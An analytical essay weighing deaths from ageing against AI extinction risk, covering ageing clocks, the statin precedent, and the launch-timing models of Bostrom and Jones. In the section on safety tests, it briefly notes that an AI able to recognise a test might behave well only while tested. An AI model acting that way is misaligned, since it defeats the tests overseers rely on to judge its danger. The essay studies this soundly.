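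Zhavoronkov replied that the lung improvements explained only a little of the change in estimated age, which is a reasonable answer to the first objection. In response to the others, he agreed to call rentosertib a candidate that needs more testing. Insilico Medicine also says its earlier laboratory findings "do not establish Rentosertib as an anti-aging therapy".

Clocks have also given conflicting results in healthy people. In a two-year American trial called CALERIE, volunteers cut their calories by about 12%. Results from one clock suggested that they were ageing 2% to 3% more slowly, while two others showed no change. A company that could choose its clock after seeing the results would have a good chance of finding one that made its drug look effective. To find out which clocks are trustworthy, researchers need to test them against several treatments known to lengthen human life. They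 have very few such treatments, and none that clearly works by slowing ageing.

### What regulators will approve

The FDA has never approved a drug to treat ageing in people. It approves drugs for particular conditions, and there is no agreed way to diagnose ageing or to tell when a patient has got better. The World Health Organization planned to include "old age" in the latest edition of its classification of diseases, but dropped the term after critics said it would encourage prejudice against older people. The FDA has been more open to drugs for ageing in pets, and in February 2025 it accepted that one from the company Loyal could reasonably be expected to extend the lives of older dogs, a step towards conditional approval.

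The lack of an official category for ageing matters less than campaigners sometimes suggest, because a company can win approval for one disease of old age and then test its drug on others. Zhavoronkov calls lung fibrosis a "gateway indication" and says his ultimate target is ageing as a whole. In the United States, doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, which is how some healthy people already get rapamycin. The lack of a category mostly affects money. Insurers are unlikely to pay for a treatment that no regulator has approved for the purpose, which can deter investors.

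Regulators could let people have treatments sooner by requiring less proof. A 2025 Montana law allows licensed clinics to sell treatments that have completed only phase 1 trials. Dying patients may think the risk is worth taking. The risk is harder to justify for a treatment meant to slow ageing in healthy people, since about half of all drugs pass phase 1 and most of those turn out not to work. Paying customers also rarely agree to take a placebo, so it would be harder to find out which treatments work.

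### From a mould to a medicine: the example of statins

Statins, which lower cholesterol, are probably the closest precedent for a drug against ageing. Healthy people take them for decades to prevent diseases of old age, and the drugs save lives.

| Year | What happened | Years since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Akira Endo, a Japanese biochemist, finds the first statin in a mould | 0 |
| 1980 | Trials stop after reports of tumours in dogs | 7 |
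| 1987 | The FDA approves lovastatin because it lowers cholesterol | 14 |
| 1994 | A large trial shows that a statin reduces deaths | 21 |
| 2007 | The WHO adds a statin to its list of essential medicines | 34 |

A 1994 trial of simvastatin, a statin, followed 4,444 people with heart disease for about five years. In that time, 12% of those on placebo died, compared with 8% of those taking the drug. Doctors had already been prescribing statins for seven years, because regulators had approved them on evidence that they lowered cholesterol. A trustworthy ageing clock, a test that estimates biological age, could save a similar amount of time by letting regulators approve treatments before trials show that people live longer.

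AI might have shortened parts of this history. Endo's team tested thousands of moulds before finding the right one, and better methods for predicting side effects might have settled the scare over the dogs, which delayed lovastatin by several years. But AI could have done little about the final stage, getting statins to the people who needed them. A study of 41 low- and middle-income countries, using surveys from 2013 to 2019, found that only 8% of people who should have been taking a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke were taking one. Among people who had already had a heart attack or stroke, 22% were. Generic statins cost a few cents a day by then, but many people had never had their cholesterol measured or had no clinic to go to for repeat prescriptions.

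Treatments can reach people much faster in an emergency. Within a year of the first COVID-19 vaccinations, more than half of the world's people had received at least one dose, though fewer than one in ten had in low-income countries. Demand for a simple anti-ageing pill would be enormous, and it might spread faster than statins did but more slowly than the vaccines.

Gene therapy would be far harder to supply. Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness, uses 150 billion virus particles per eye. Hemgenix, which treats haemophilia through the liver, uses about 9,000 times as many in an adult and costs $3.5 million. Even if partial reprogramming works in the eye, as Life Biosciences hopes, making enough to treat the whole body would be an enormous manufacturing problem, even for far fewer than a billion patients. AI could reduce these costs, but factories, trained staff and refrigerated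 transport would still take years to put in place. Estimates of the lives lost to each year of delay therefore depend much more on when a cure reaches most patients than on when a laboratory discovers it.

### Forecasts from people with less at stake

Official forecasters expect slow progress. The United Nations' 2024 projections show life expectancy at birth rising from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation forecast a rise from 73.6 in 2022 to 78.1 in 2050. Both amount to a gain of about two months per year. The trustees of the US Social Security system assume that death rates will fall by less than 1% a year in the long run, compared with the roughly 10% a year that de Grey sets as the threshold for escape velocity.

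These forecasters don't profit from talk of cures, but they didn't set out to test the claims about AI. They mostly extend past trends, so they give almost no weight to the chance that a technology will break those trends. Their forecasts are a good guide to what will happen if AI makes little difference, but they are little help in judging how much difference it will make.

In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults what they thought would happen by 2050. About 69% expected a cure for most forms of cancer, but only 25% thought the average American would live to at least 120. The public evidently distinguished curing disease from ending ageing, a distinction missing from some later predictions. The survey is little use as a forecast, though, because few respondents knew much about biology and none had seen today's AI.

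In 2021 the statisticians Michael Pearce and Adrian Raftery used records of people who had lived past 110 to estimate the greatest age anyone would reach by the end of the century. They thought it almost certain that somebody would break Jeanne Calment's record of 122, and put the chance of somebody reaching 127 at 68% and 130 at 13%. Their method relies on past death rates, so a real treatment for ageing would make it obsolete, but their estimates show how far predictions of escape velocity depart from the historical record. Anyone who turns 130 by 2100 is already at least 55. If Kurzweil is right about the 2030s, a great many people of that age will reach 130, whereas Pearce and Raftery thought that probably nobody would.

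## The argument that slowing AI costs lives

Anyone who dies the year before a cure arrives has missed it by a year, and if people deliberately slowed the work down, that year was their choice. The case against slowing AI turns this thought into an argument with five premises:

1. Advanced AI would end most natural death.
2. It would do so sooner if people built it sooner.
3. Its treatments could have saved the people who die in the meantime.
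4. Those deaths are a cost of delay.
5. The risk that waiting avoids does not outweigh that cost.

So, the argument concludes, people should not slow AI down.

The opening premise is a forecast, and nobody has yet stopped ageing even in a mouse. But the argument doesn't depend on certainty. If AI has only a 20% chance of ending natural death, a year of delay would still lead to a fifth as many deaths on average as it would if success were certain.

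Saying that slowing AI "costs" lives can also imply that it harms people. A scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not harmed the patients it would have saved, while someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint has harmed the surgeon's patient. A legal pause on AI lies between these cases, and people disagree about whether to call its effects harm. The answer affects who deserves blame but not how many people die, so a government considering a pause should count the deaths either way.

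Someone can accept the first four premises and still want to slow AI down, because those premises show only that some people would die because of a delay. Whether the delay is still justified depends on how much safer it would make AI.

### The dragon and the missile

The moral case for hurrying is older than today's AI. In *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), a dragon eats thousands of old people every day, rising to 100,000 over the centuries. Most people accept this as a fact of life, and the king's adviser on morality calls it a blessing. When engineers work out how to build a missile that could kill the dragon, the king is too busy hunting tigers and rattlesnakes to read their petitions. Once he agrees to fund it, the project takes twelve years. After the missile kills the dragon, he asks in despair why they didn't start sooner.

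The dragon stands for ageing, which Bostrom estimates kills about 70 people a minute. That is almost 37 million a year, so if a cure came in 25 years instead of 24, more people would die in the extra year than lived in Canada when he wrote. The fable is about ageing research, not AI. Bostrom uses it to call for a large research programme, which would carry no risk of killing everyone.

One scene does involve a trade-off between speed and safety. A week before the planned launch, the project's lead scientist tells the king that the missile is ready. Launching that night would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years. The king sends her back to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year delay would mean 146 million deaths, so the extra week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by about half a percentage point (0.7 / 146). The king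 later regrets the years of neglect, but nothing in the story suggests that he was wrong to wait the week.

The king's engineers could also have tried again after a miss. If a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to build a better one, so the king's reasoning supports even more checking for AI.

### Kelsey Piper's grandparents

The journalist Kelsey Piper applied the argument to AI in her 2023 essay *The Costs of Caution*. She was responding to a Twitter user who had objected to calls for a moratorium, citing people with terminal illnesses who might not live until Christmas. Piper thought the objection deserved serious consideration. About 150,000 people die each day, and she argued that sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of these deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and she thought AI could supply hundreds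 of millions of better ones. Someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should therefore think there is a good chance it will arrive within years of such AI.

She also had a personal reason to want advanced AI soon. Since she was fifteen, she had hoped that science would advance fast enough for her grandparents to see their great-great-grandchildren marry. They were now in their nineties, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years. She still wanted AI development to slow down, because the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high. In judging the risk, she assumed little progress on making AI safe, but she was optimistic about what people could achieve with a lot more time.

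Piper also criticised people on her own side who ask why anyone would risk the world for "trivial toys". She argued that the hopes and the fears both rest on the belief that AI could do everything people can and much more.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* starts from the same symmetry and reaches the opposite conclusion. (Longtermists give great weight to effects on the very distant future.) It uses a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, in which AI quickly invents molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells. The essay argues that such machines could just as easily cure ageing as kill people. This is a fair reply to anyone who fears AI's power but dismisses its promised benefits. But "just as easily" goes too far, because killing people is usually easier than healing them. Someone could cause a global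 catastrophe with an engineered virus without understanding why arteries stiffen or running a clinical trial.

### Counting the deaths

Bostrom's 2026 figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. That is the most that a year of delay could cost on a simple count. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk means 82 million deaths on average. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers extinction risk by

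r = D / N = 62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points

where D is the number of deaths a year and N is the number of people alive. This is just the share of the world's population that dies each year. An average person has about a 0.76% chance of dying during a one-year wait, and so gains from waiting if it makes AI less likely to kill them by more than that.

Whether a year's delay is in someone's own interest depends on their age, though. An American of 90 has a 13.8% chance of dying within the year, so the delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about 14 percentage points to benefit Piper's grandparents. For a 20-year-old, it would have to lower the risk by only about 0.07 points.

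*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* gives two examples that are consistent with this count. Its author would clearly accept a year's delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, which would save 820 million lives on average and lose 62 million. The author would not consider a decade's delay worthwhile for a one-point cut, which would save 82 million lives on average and lose about 620 million. The essay puts the decade's toll at "nearly a billion", which is too high at present death rates even if deaths from every cause are counted, but the corrected toll is still far larger than the number of lives saved.

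The size of the risk limits how much delay it can justify. If the chance of extinction is 1%, removing it completely justifies at most about sixteen months of delay. If the chance is 10%, removing it justifies up to thirteen years, and a one-year pause is worthwhile only if it removes more than about a thirteenth of the risk. But someone who thinks waiting would not make AI safer should oppose delay at either level, so the case for delay depends mainly on how fast the risk falls. Formal timing models include such a rate, but nobody has measured it.

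The same essay argues that the rate is close to zero. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and the essay argues that AI will become safer in the same way. That is plausible for faults that appear in ordinary use. However, a pause on more capable models would leave existing ones in use, so people could keep learning from them. Investigators and manufacturers can also learn from a plane crash, but the method fails if a mistake causes human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

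### Correcting the count

The figure of 62 million depends on the unlikely assumptions that AI would prevent every death and that a year's delay in AI would add exactly a year's deaths.

Some deaths have little to do with ageing. De Grey's test counts only deaths from causes that rarely kill young adults, which gives about 110,000 a day, or 40 million a year. Using this count lowers the break-even figure to 0.49 points. The count leaves out the deaths of small children, most of which ordinary medicine could already prevent.

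Treatments would also arrive gradually, but this mainly changes who dies because of a delay, rather than how many. Suppose treatments reach another 5% of the people who need them each year for twenty years. Postponing the whole programme by a year would leave coverage five percentage points lower in each of those years, causing about 2 million extra deaths a year, which still adds up to 40 million. Most people who die during the delay itself would have died anyway, because the treatments were not ready. The extra deaths come later, among people who die shortly before treatment would have reached them.

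Delay would lead to fewer deaths if some people would never get the treatments for ageing, just as most people in poorer countries who need statins still don't get them. If a quarter of the people who needed the treatments never got them, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths instead of 40 million.

A year's delay in AI might delay medicine by less than a year, but only if people can use the pause to do work that would otherwise have come later. Slow clinical trials alone would not shorten the delay, because a drug that needs seven years of testing after AI designs it would still arrive a year late. During the pause, people could build clinics, for example, or run the long studies needed to prove that a marker of ageing predicts survival. They could also look for drugs with the AI they already have, though how far safer tools could replace superintelligence is a separate dispute.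 If such work recovered half of the lost year, the death toll would fall to 15 million.

Deaths also differ in how many years they take away. With ordinary lifespans, extinction seems worse per person than death from ageing, because it would kill children as well as people of 90. But if AI could make everyone young again, a 90-year-old would have as many centuries ahead as a child, and age would make almost no difference.

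The comparison changes a great deal if AI achieves less. Suppose a one-time treatment gave older people the health and death rates of people 20 years younger. At American death rates, an 80-year-old who received it could expect about 24 more years. An average person killed by extinction would lose about 60 years, the 40 that Bostrom assumes people have left now plus the extra 20. Each death from delay would then count for about 40% as much as a death from extinction.

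| Assumption added at each step | Lives lost to a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 62 million | 0.76 points |
| Only deaths from ageing count | 40 million | 0.49 points |
| A quarter of people never get treatment | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| Medicine makes up half of the lost year | 15 million | 0.18 points |
| Treatment makes people only 20 years younger | 15 million, losing about 24 years each | 0.07 points |

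The quarter and the half are only illustrations. Someone who expects universal access and a full year's delay would leave the figure at 0.49 points. Any doubt about whether AI would end ageing lowers every figure in proportion.

A year's delay would do more harm if AI could halt ageing but not reverse it, because everybody would be a year older when the treatment arrived and would stay that way. Around the age of 40, the yearly risk of death rises by about 7% with each year of age. A 40-year-old American who waited a year would therefore lose about 30 of the 460 years she could otherwise expect. That loss is far more serious for her than the 0.2% chance of dying during the wait, though most of it would be undone if people later learned to reverse ageing.

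### Delay and permanent prohibition

Many proposals to slow AI are for a delay rather than a permanent ban. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked the industry to increase AI's abilities more slowly, not to stop, as Grech (2026) notes in *Dario Is Right*. The argument from lost lives is far stronger against a ban than against a delay. By a simple count, a year's delay deprives 62 million people of the chance of a much longer life, while a permanent ban deprives all 8.2 billion people now alive, about 130 times as many. If only people now alive count, and AI really would save them, a permanent ban makes sense only if extinction is nearly certain without one. Giving weight to future generations can change that conclusion.

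Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. He prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while the patient will die without surgery. This is a good argument against never operating, but a weaker one against waiting. His patient has only months to live, whereas the average person has about 40 years, and a patient with that long left could sensibly wait for a better surgeon.

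The longer advanced AI is delayed, the more people would die before the delay ended, and for them it would be no different from a permanent ban. A 60-year halt would outlast most people now alive. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the treaty they propose has no end date. Bostrom notes that they nevertheless seem to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long wait.

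A short pause might also turn into a long one. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI now advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money. If a pause interrupted that investment, the money would be hard to bring back, and progress would depend on the slow improvement of computer chips. The writer thinks a pause would probably end the prospect of superintelligence, and considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

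Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk that a halt to AI would last for an extremely long time. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who worry about such a long halt to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

On a simple count, whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on how much AI would extend people's lives. If AI would save everyone now alive, each percentage point of risk that a pause becomes permanent means 82 million expected deaths, the same as a percentage point of extinction risk. A pause that cut extinction risk by two points but had a 2% chance of never ending would then save no lives on balance. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, each person would lose 20 years in a permanent halt and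 60 in an extinction, so the same pause would still be well worth it.

Grace's argument about permanence is more convincing, at least where money is concerned. If chips keep improving, as wolajacy expects, building superintelligence will keep getting cheaper, and someone will eventually be able to afford it even without today's investors. AI also lost much of its funding in the 1970s and again around 1990, and recovered both times. Laws can be harder to undo. The United States' 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted more than fifty years. A ban on AI would probably come under much more pressure, because far more people want to avoid dying than want supersonic flights, but a pause with a set end date would not need that pressure to end it.

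## How much risk longer lives could justify: the models of Bostrom and Jones

Counting deaths shows how much safer a year's delay must make AI to be justified, but not how many years to wait. Bostrom tries to answer that by working out which launch date would give people now alive the most years of life. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth and longer lives. In both models, the prospect of much longer lives justifies risks that most people would find shocking, and both results depend heavily on a few assumptions.

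### Launching now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, their death rate drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Writing x for the chance of failure, launching gives people more years on average if

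(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching superintelligence raises expected years of life if the extinction risk, x, is below the break-even level of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The result is so high because the prize is so large. If AI added only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general version also allows for better lives:

x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0)

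Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year is now, the break-even risk would rise from 33% to 67%.

Bostrom has denied that 97% is the risk he thinks humanity should accept, although his paper heads its table of such figures "Acceptable AI-risk". The calculation shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%. It leaves out how the gains and losses fall on different people, and it gives the thousandth extra year the same weight as the first. Bostrom also writes that the analysis as a whole doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

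The comparison with never launching is also the most favourable to launching, because it leaves out the option of waiting until superintelligence is safer.

### How long to wait

The second model therefore lets people choose the date, while research gradually makes superintelligence safer. It uses these quantities:

- m0 = 1/40 = 0.025, the yearly death rate before launch
- m1 = 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0007, the yearly death rate after a successful launch
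- p0, the chance that everyone dies if the launch happens today
- g, the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year
- r = −ln(1 − g), the same rate of progress in the form that continuous time requires
- t, the number of years until launch

After t years the risk has fallen to p0·e^(−rt). The average number of years a person can expect is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

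The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best delay, t*, is where waiting any longer would stop raising this total:

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so r is 0.105. With a starting risk of 20%, the expression in brackets is 1.07, and the best delay is 0.67 years, or about eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is about nine years. With a starting risk of 5%, it is zero.

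Under the formula, people should launch once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), which is 18.6% in this example. At that point, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, just enough to make up for the deaths during that year. The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach this threshold, but not the threshold itself, so someone who repeated the calculation every year would keep getting the same launch date.

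| Risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | none | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months | 2 years |

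Long delays make sense only if the starting risk is high and safety improves slowly. A short delay is enough if safety improves fast, and if it hardly improves, people die while they wait and get little in return. This explains why, in some cases, the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 95% risk of doom, a result the mathematician Olle Häggström highlights in *Full speed ahead* (Häggström). With these numbers, that happens only if safety work removes less than about 0.06% of the risk each year. Waiting is then almost useless, so the choice is again between launching now and never launching.

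An awkward consequence of the rule is that people should take more risk the worse they are at making AI safe, so a developer who neglected safety research could cite the model as a reason to launch sooner. This follows only because the rate of safety progress is fixed in the model. If safety were improving by 1% a year, it would be sensible to try to speed that up.

In the same equations, launching immediately at a starting risk of 50% gives people 700 years of life on average. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to wait nine years, which gives them about 910. If more research made the risk fall by 50% a year, launching at the best date would give them about 1,230. In this example, faster safety work adds more years than choosing the best date does.

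### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, ρ, which he usually sets at 3% a year. At that rate, a year of life 50 years from now counts for about a fifth as much as one today. 1,400 years of life are then worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people have now are worth 18. Discounting alone lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44% in the choice between now and never.

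It also makes people wait longer. The risk at which they should launch becomes (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r), which is 15.1% instead of 18.6% when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

If life after a successful launch is also better than life today, waiting means living a worse life for longer. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good, people should launch once the risk falls to 24.7%. A higher discount rate now favours launching earlier, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But even if life after launch were infinitely good, people should wait until the risk fell to 34%, because a short wait is worthwhile if it makes them more likely to get that life.

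The next change is to make people cautious. As Bostrom points out, few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He represents this with a standard formula from economics:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

Here x is a person's total years of life, discounted and adjusted for quality, and u is how much that total is worth to them. The higher γ is, the less each extra year adds to u. His main value for γ is 0.26, which comes from health economics research.

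This table shows how each change alters the best delay if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Caution (γ = 0.26) | about 1 year | about 8.5 years |

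With a starting risk of 5%, the best delay is zero in every version. The changes partly cancel out, so Bostrom can say they don't overturn the basic result.

A γ of 0.26 still implies a fairly high tolerance for risk. Someone with 40 years left and no discounting would take the coin toss if heads gave them 102 years, and many people surely wouldn't. In the choice between now and never, a γ of 0.26 lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%. The estimates behind this γ also concern lives of ordinary length. Nobody knows how people would value their nine-hundredth year, and answers about a few decades are probably a poor guide.

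### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

The model so far assumes that risk falls at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks safety research is more likely to speed up sharply once AGI exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they could examine the real system under controlled conditions, raise its abilities slowly while looking for faults, and use it to help with the work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade. His model has a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years at roughly the old pace, and finally a long period of very slow progress.

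Invented rates can show the effect of safety progress that slows over time. Suppose safety work removes risk at a rate of 90% a year for the first three months after AGI arrives, 50% a year for the next twelve, and 10% a year after that. A risk of 50% on arrival then falls to 28% after three months and 14% after fifteen. After that, progress is too slow to justify the deaths that would occur during a longer wait, so the best time to launch is at fifteen months. If progress were a steady 10% a year, the best wait would be nine years, and the risk at launch would be higher. With the slowing rates, the best wait is also fifteen months if the risk on arrival is 20%, and about three months if it is 5%.

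This pattern gives people a reason to hurry before AGI arrives. If a month of research just after its arrival makes them much safer than a month of research before it, they should reach AGI quickly and do the research then. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he lets people choose both the speed of development and the length of the pause, the best launch date is often earlier than it would be without intervention. In one example, AGI would normally take five years to arrive, and the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start.

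The advice to hurry towards AGI is much less secure than the advice to pause once it arrives. A pause looks worthwhile under many assumptions, but hurrying is worthwhile only if the windfall is real and large, which Bostrom assumes rather than derives from evidence. If work on today's systems carries over well, research time lost before AGI could be as valuable as time gained after it. Hurrying also helps only if somebody can stop at the right moment. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead, so without cooperation a pause could be too short, and he lists many ways in which a badly made pause could backfire.

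The last version adds safety tests. Nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, so Bostrom gives equal weight to seven possible risks between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. It then falls to about 24% if the system passes or rises to about 64% if it fails.

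When the model includes tests, the best plan is to let the results determine the launch date, launching early if the system keeps passing and holding back if it keeps failing. The expected delay is typically no more than a year or two, unless the system was very dangerous when it arrived. The tests are crude, though, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. The model also treats each result as fresh evidence. A system that could recognise a test and behave well during it might pass every time, and a long run of passes would then be much weaker evidence than the model implies.

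### Jones: growth, wealth and survival

Jones reached a similar result from a different starting point in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that a journal published the next year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). He focuses mainly on how much richer AI could make people. In his first model, AI makes people 10% richer every year it runs, but each year it also has a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep their gains.

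They should keep it running until

value of a year of life = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

with the value of a year of life measured in multiples of what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts that value at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10. So people should let AI run until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years' consumption.

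How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they consume more. Jones measures this with the same kind of γ as Bostrom, applied to consumption instead of years of life. Doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if γ is 1, cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2, and cuts it to an eighth if γ is 3.

| γ | How long to run AI | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk |
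|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

With a γ of 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side of the rule falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should run the AI at all, whatever their γ. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", so the model can't show whether to stop, but it does show that the answer depends heavily on the yearly risk, which nobody knows.

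When γ is 2 or more, no amount of money can make life more than slightly better in the model. At a γ of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. A year is therefore worth 6 now and would approach 7 as wealth grew without limit, so people would be unwise to risk much of what they have for a chance at that gain.

The second model has a single risk of extinction, which people either accept or refuse, and it allows AI to lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and in one version the death rate halves, so that people live to 200 on average. People should use AI if the risk is below

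1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

where welfare is the value of everyone's future years, discounted at an effective rate of 1% a year on top of the death rate.

| γ | Highest risk worth taking if AI only makes people richer | Highest risk worth taking if it also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Cautious people who would refuse a 5% risk of extinction for wealth would thus accept more than 25% for longer lives. *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), quotes Jones describing this jump as a surprise. Even infinite wealth would raise the risk they would accept only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

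Longer lives can justify more risk than extra money can because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. Extra money makes each year a little better, and less so as people get richer, while a lower death rate gives them more years. Jones (2025) put it more bluntly in a talk in November 2025: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." With a 1% death rate and a 1% discount rate, future years lose value at 2% a year and add up to 50 years' worth of life. Halving the death rate raises the total to 67. That gain of a third justifies up to a 25% risk of death (1 − 50/67), which accounts for most of the 29%.

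Putting Bostrom's 1,400 years into Jones's model, with γ at 2 and everything else unchanged, raises the highest acceptable risk to about 50%. This is far below the 97% in Bostrom's first calculation, mostly because Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and that calculation doesn't discount it at all. The discount rate therefore deserves at least as much attention as the lifespan when people disagree about these models.

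Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI extends lives. If AI only makes people infinitely rich, Jones finds that weighting the future more heavily cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too.

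The second result depends on the choice being between launching AI now and never launching it. If later generations could still have long lives after a safer launch, they would lose very little by waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't fall any further, and then make the calculation. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to cover safety gained by pausing or investing.

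*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the closest forerunner of Bostrom's timing model, shows why it matters whose survival is at stake. In the model, people should launch AGI when waiting raises the chance of success no faster than it raises the risk that some other danger ends the future first. Those dangers are catastrophes such as nuclear war for humanity as a whole, but a selfish person also counts threats to their own life, such as heart disease, and so has much more reason to hurry. Binder warns that better safety techniques might tempt such people into gambles they would otherwise have refused.

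### What Jones would spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones places the same high value on life as in his earlier work, but he takes for granted that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head.

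How much people should spend depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and research could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a whole year's national income on this research would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income a year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its income to limit deaths from COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

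Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of national income, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, usually because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it.

This is consistent with the earlier paper, because someone might accept a 25% risk to live to 200 if that were the only option, and still spend heavily to reduce the risk first. Together, the two papers provide a considerably stronger case for much more safety research than for launching at high risk.

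### How much depends on 1,400 years

The exact number of years gained has little effect on the best launch date, because once the gain is very large, people mainly want to maximise their chance of getting it. If safety work removed 10% of the risk each year and a successful launch gave people a million years instead of 1,400, the best delay would fall from eight months to five months for a starting risk of 20%. For a starting risk of 50%, it would still be about nine years.

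The best delay depends heavily on whether AI would end ageing or only add a couple of decades to people's lives. If people could expect to live another 60 years instead of 40, the best delay would be about 11 years with a starting risk of 20%, and between 19 and 20 years with a starting risk of 50%.

Both models also assume that an AI which doesn't kill everyone will certainly deliver the longer lives. Nobody has stopped ageing in any mammal, so that certainty is hard to defend. The table shows the break-even risk in the choice between now and never if a safe superintelligence might fail to end ageing, leaving lifespans as they are now.

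| Chance that a safe superintelligence ends ageing | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 20% | 87% | 14% |
| 5% | 63% | 4% |
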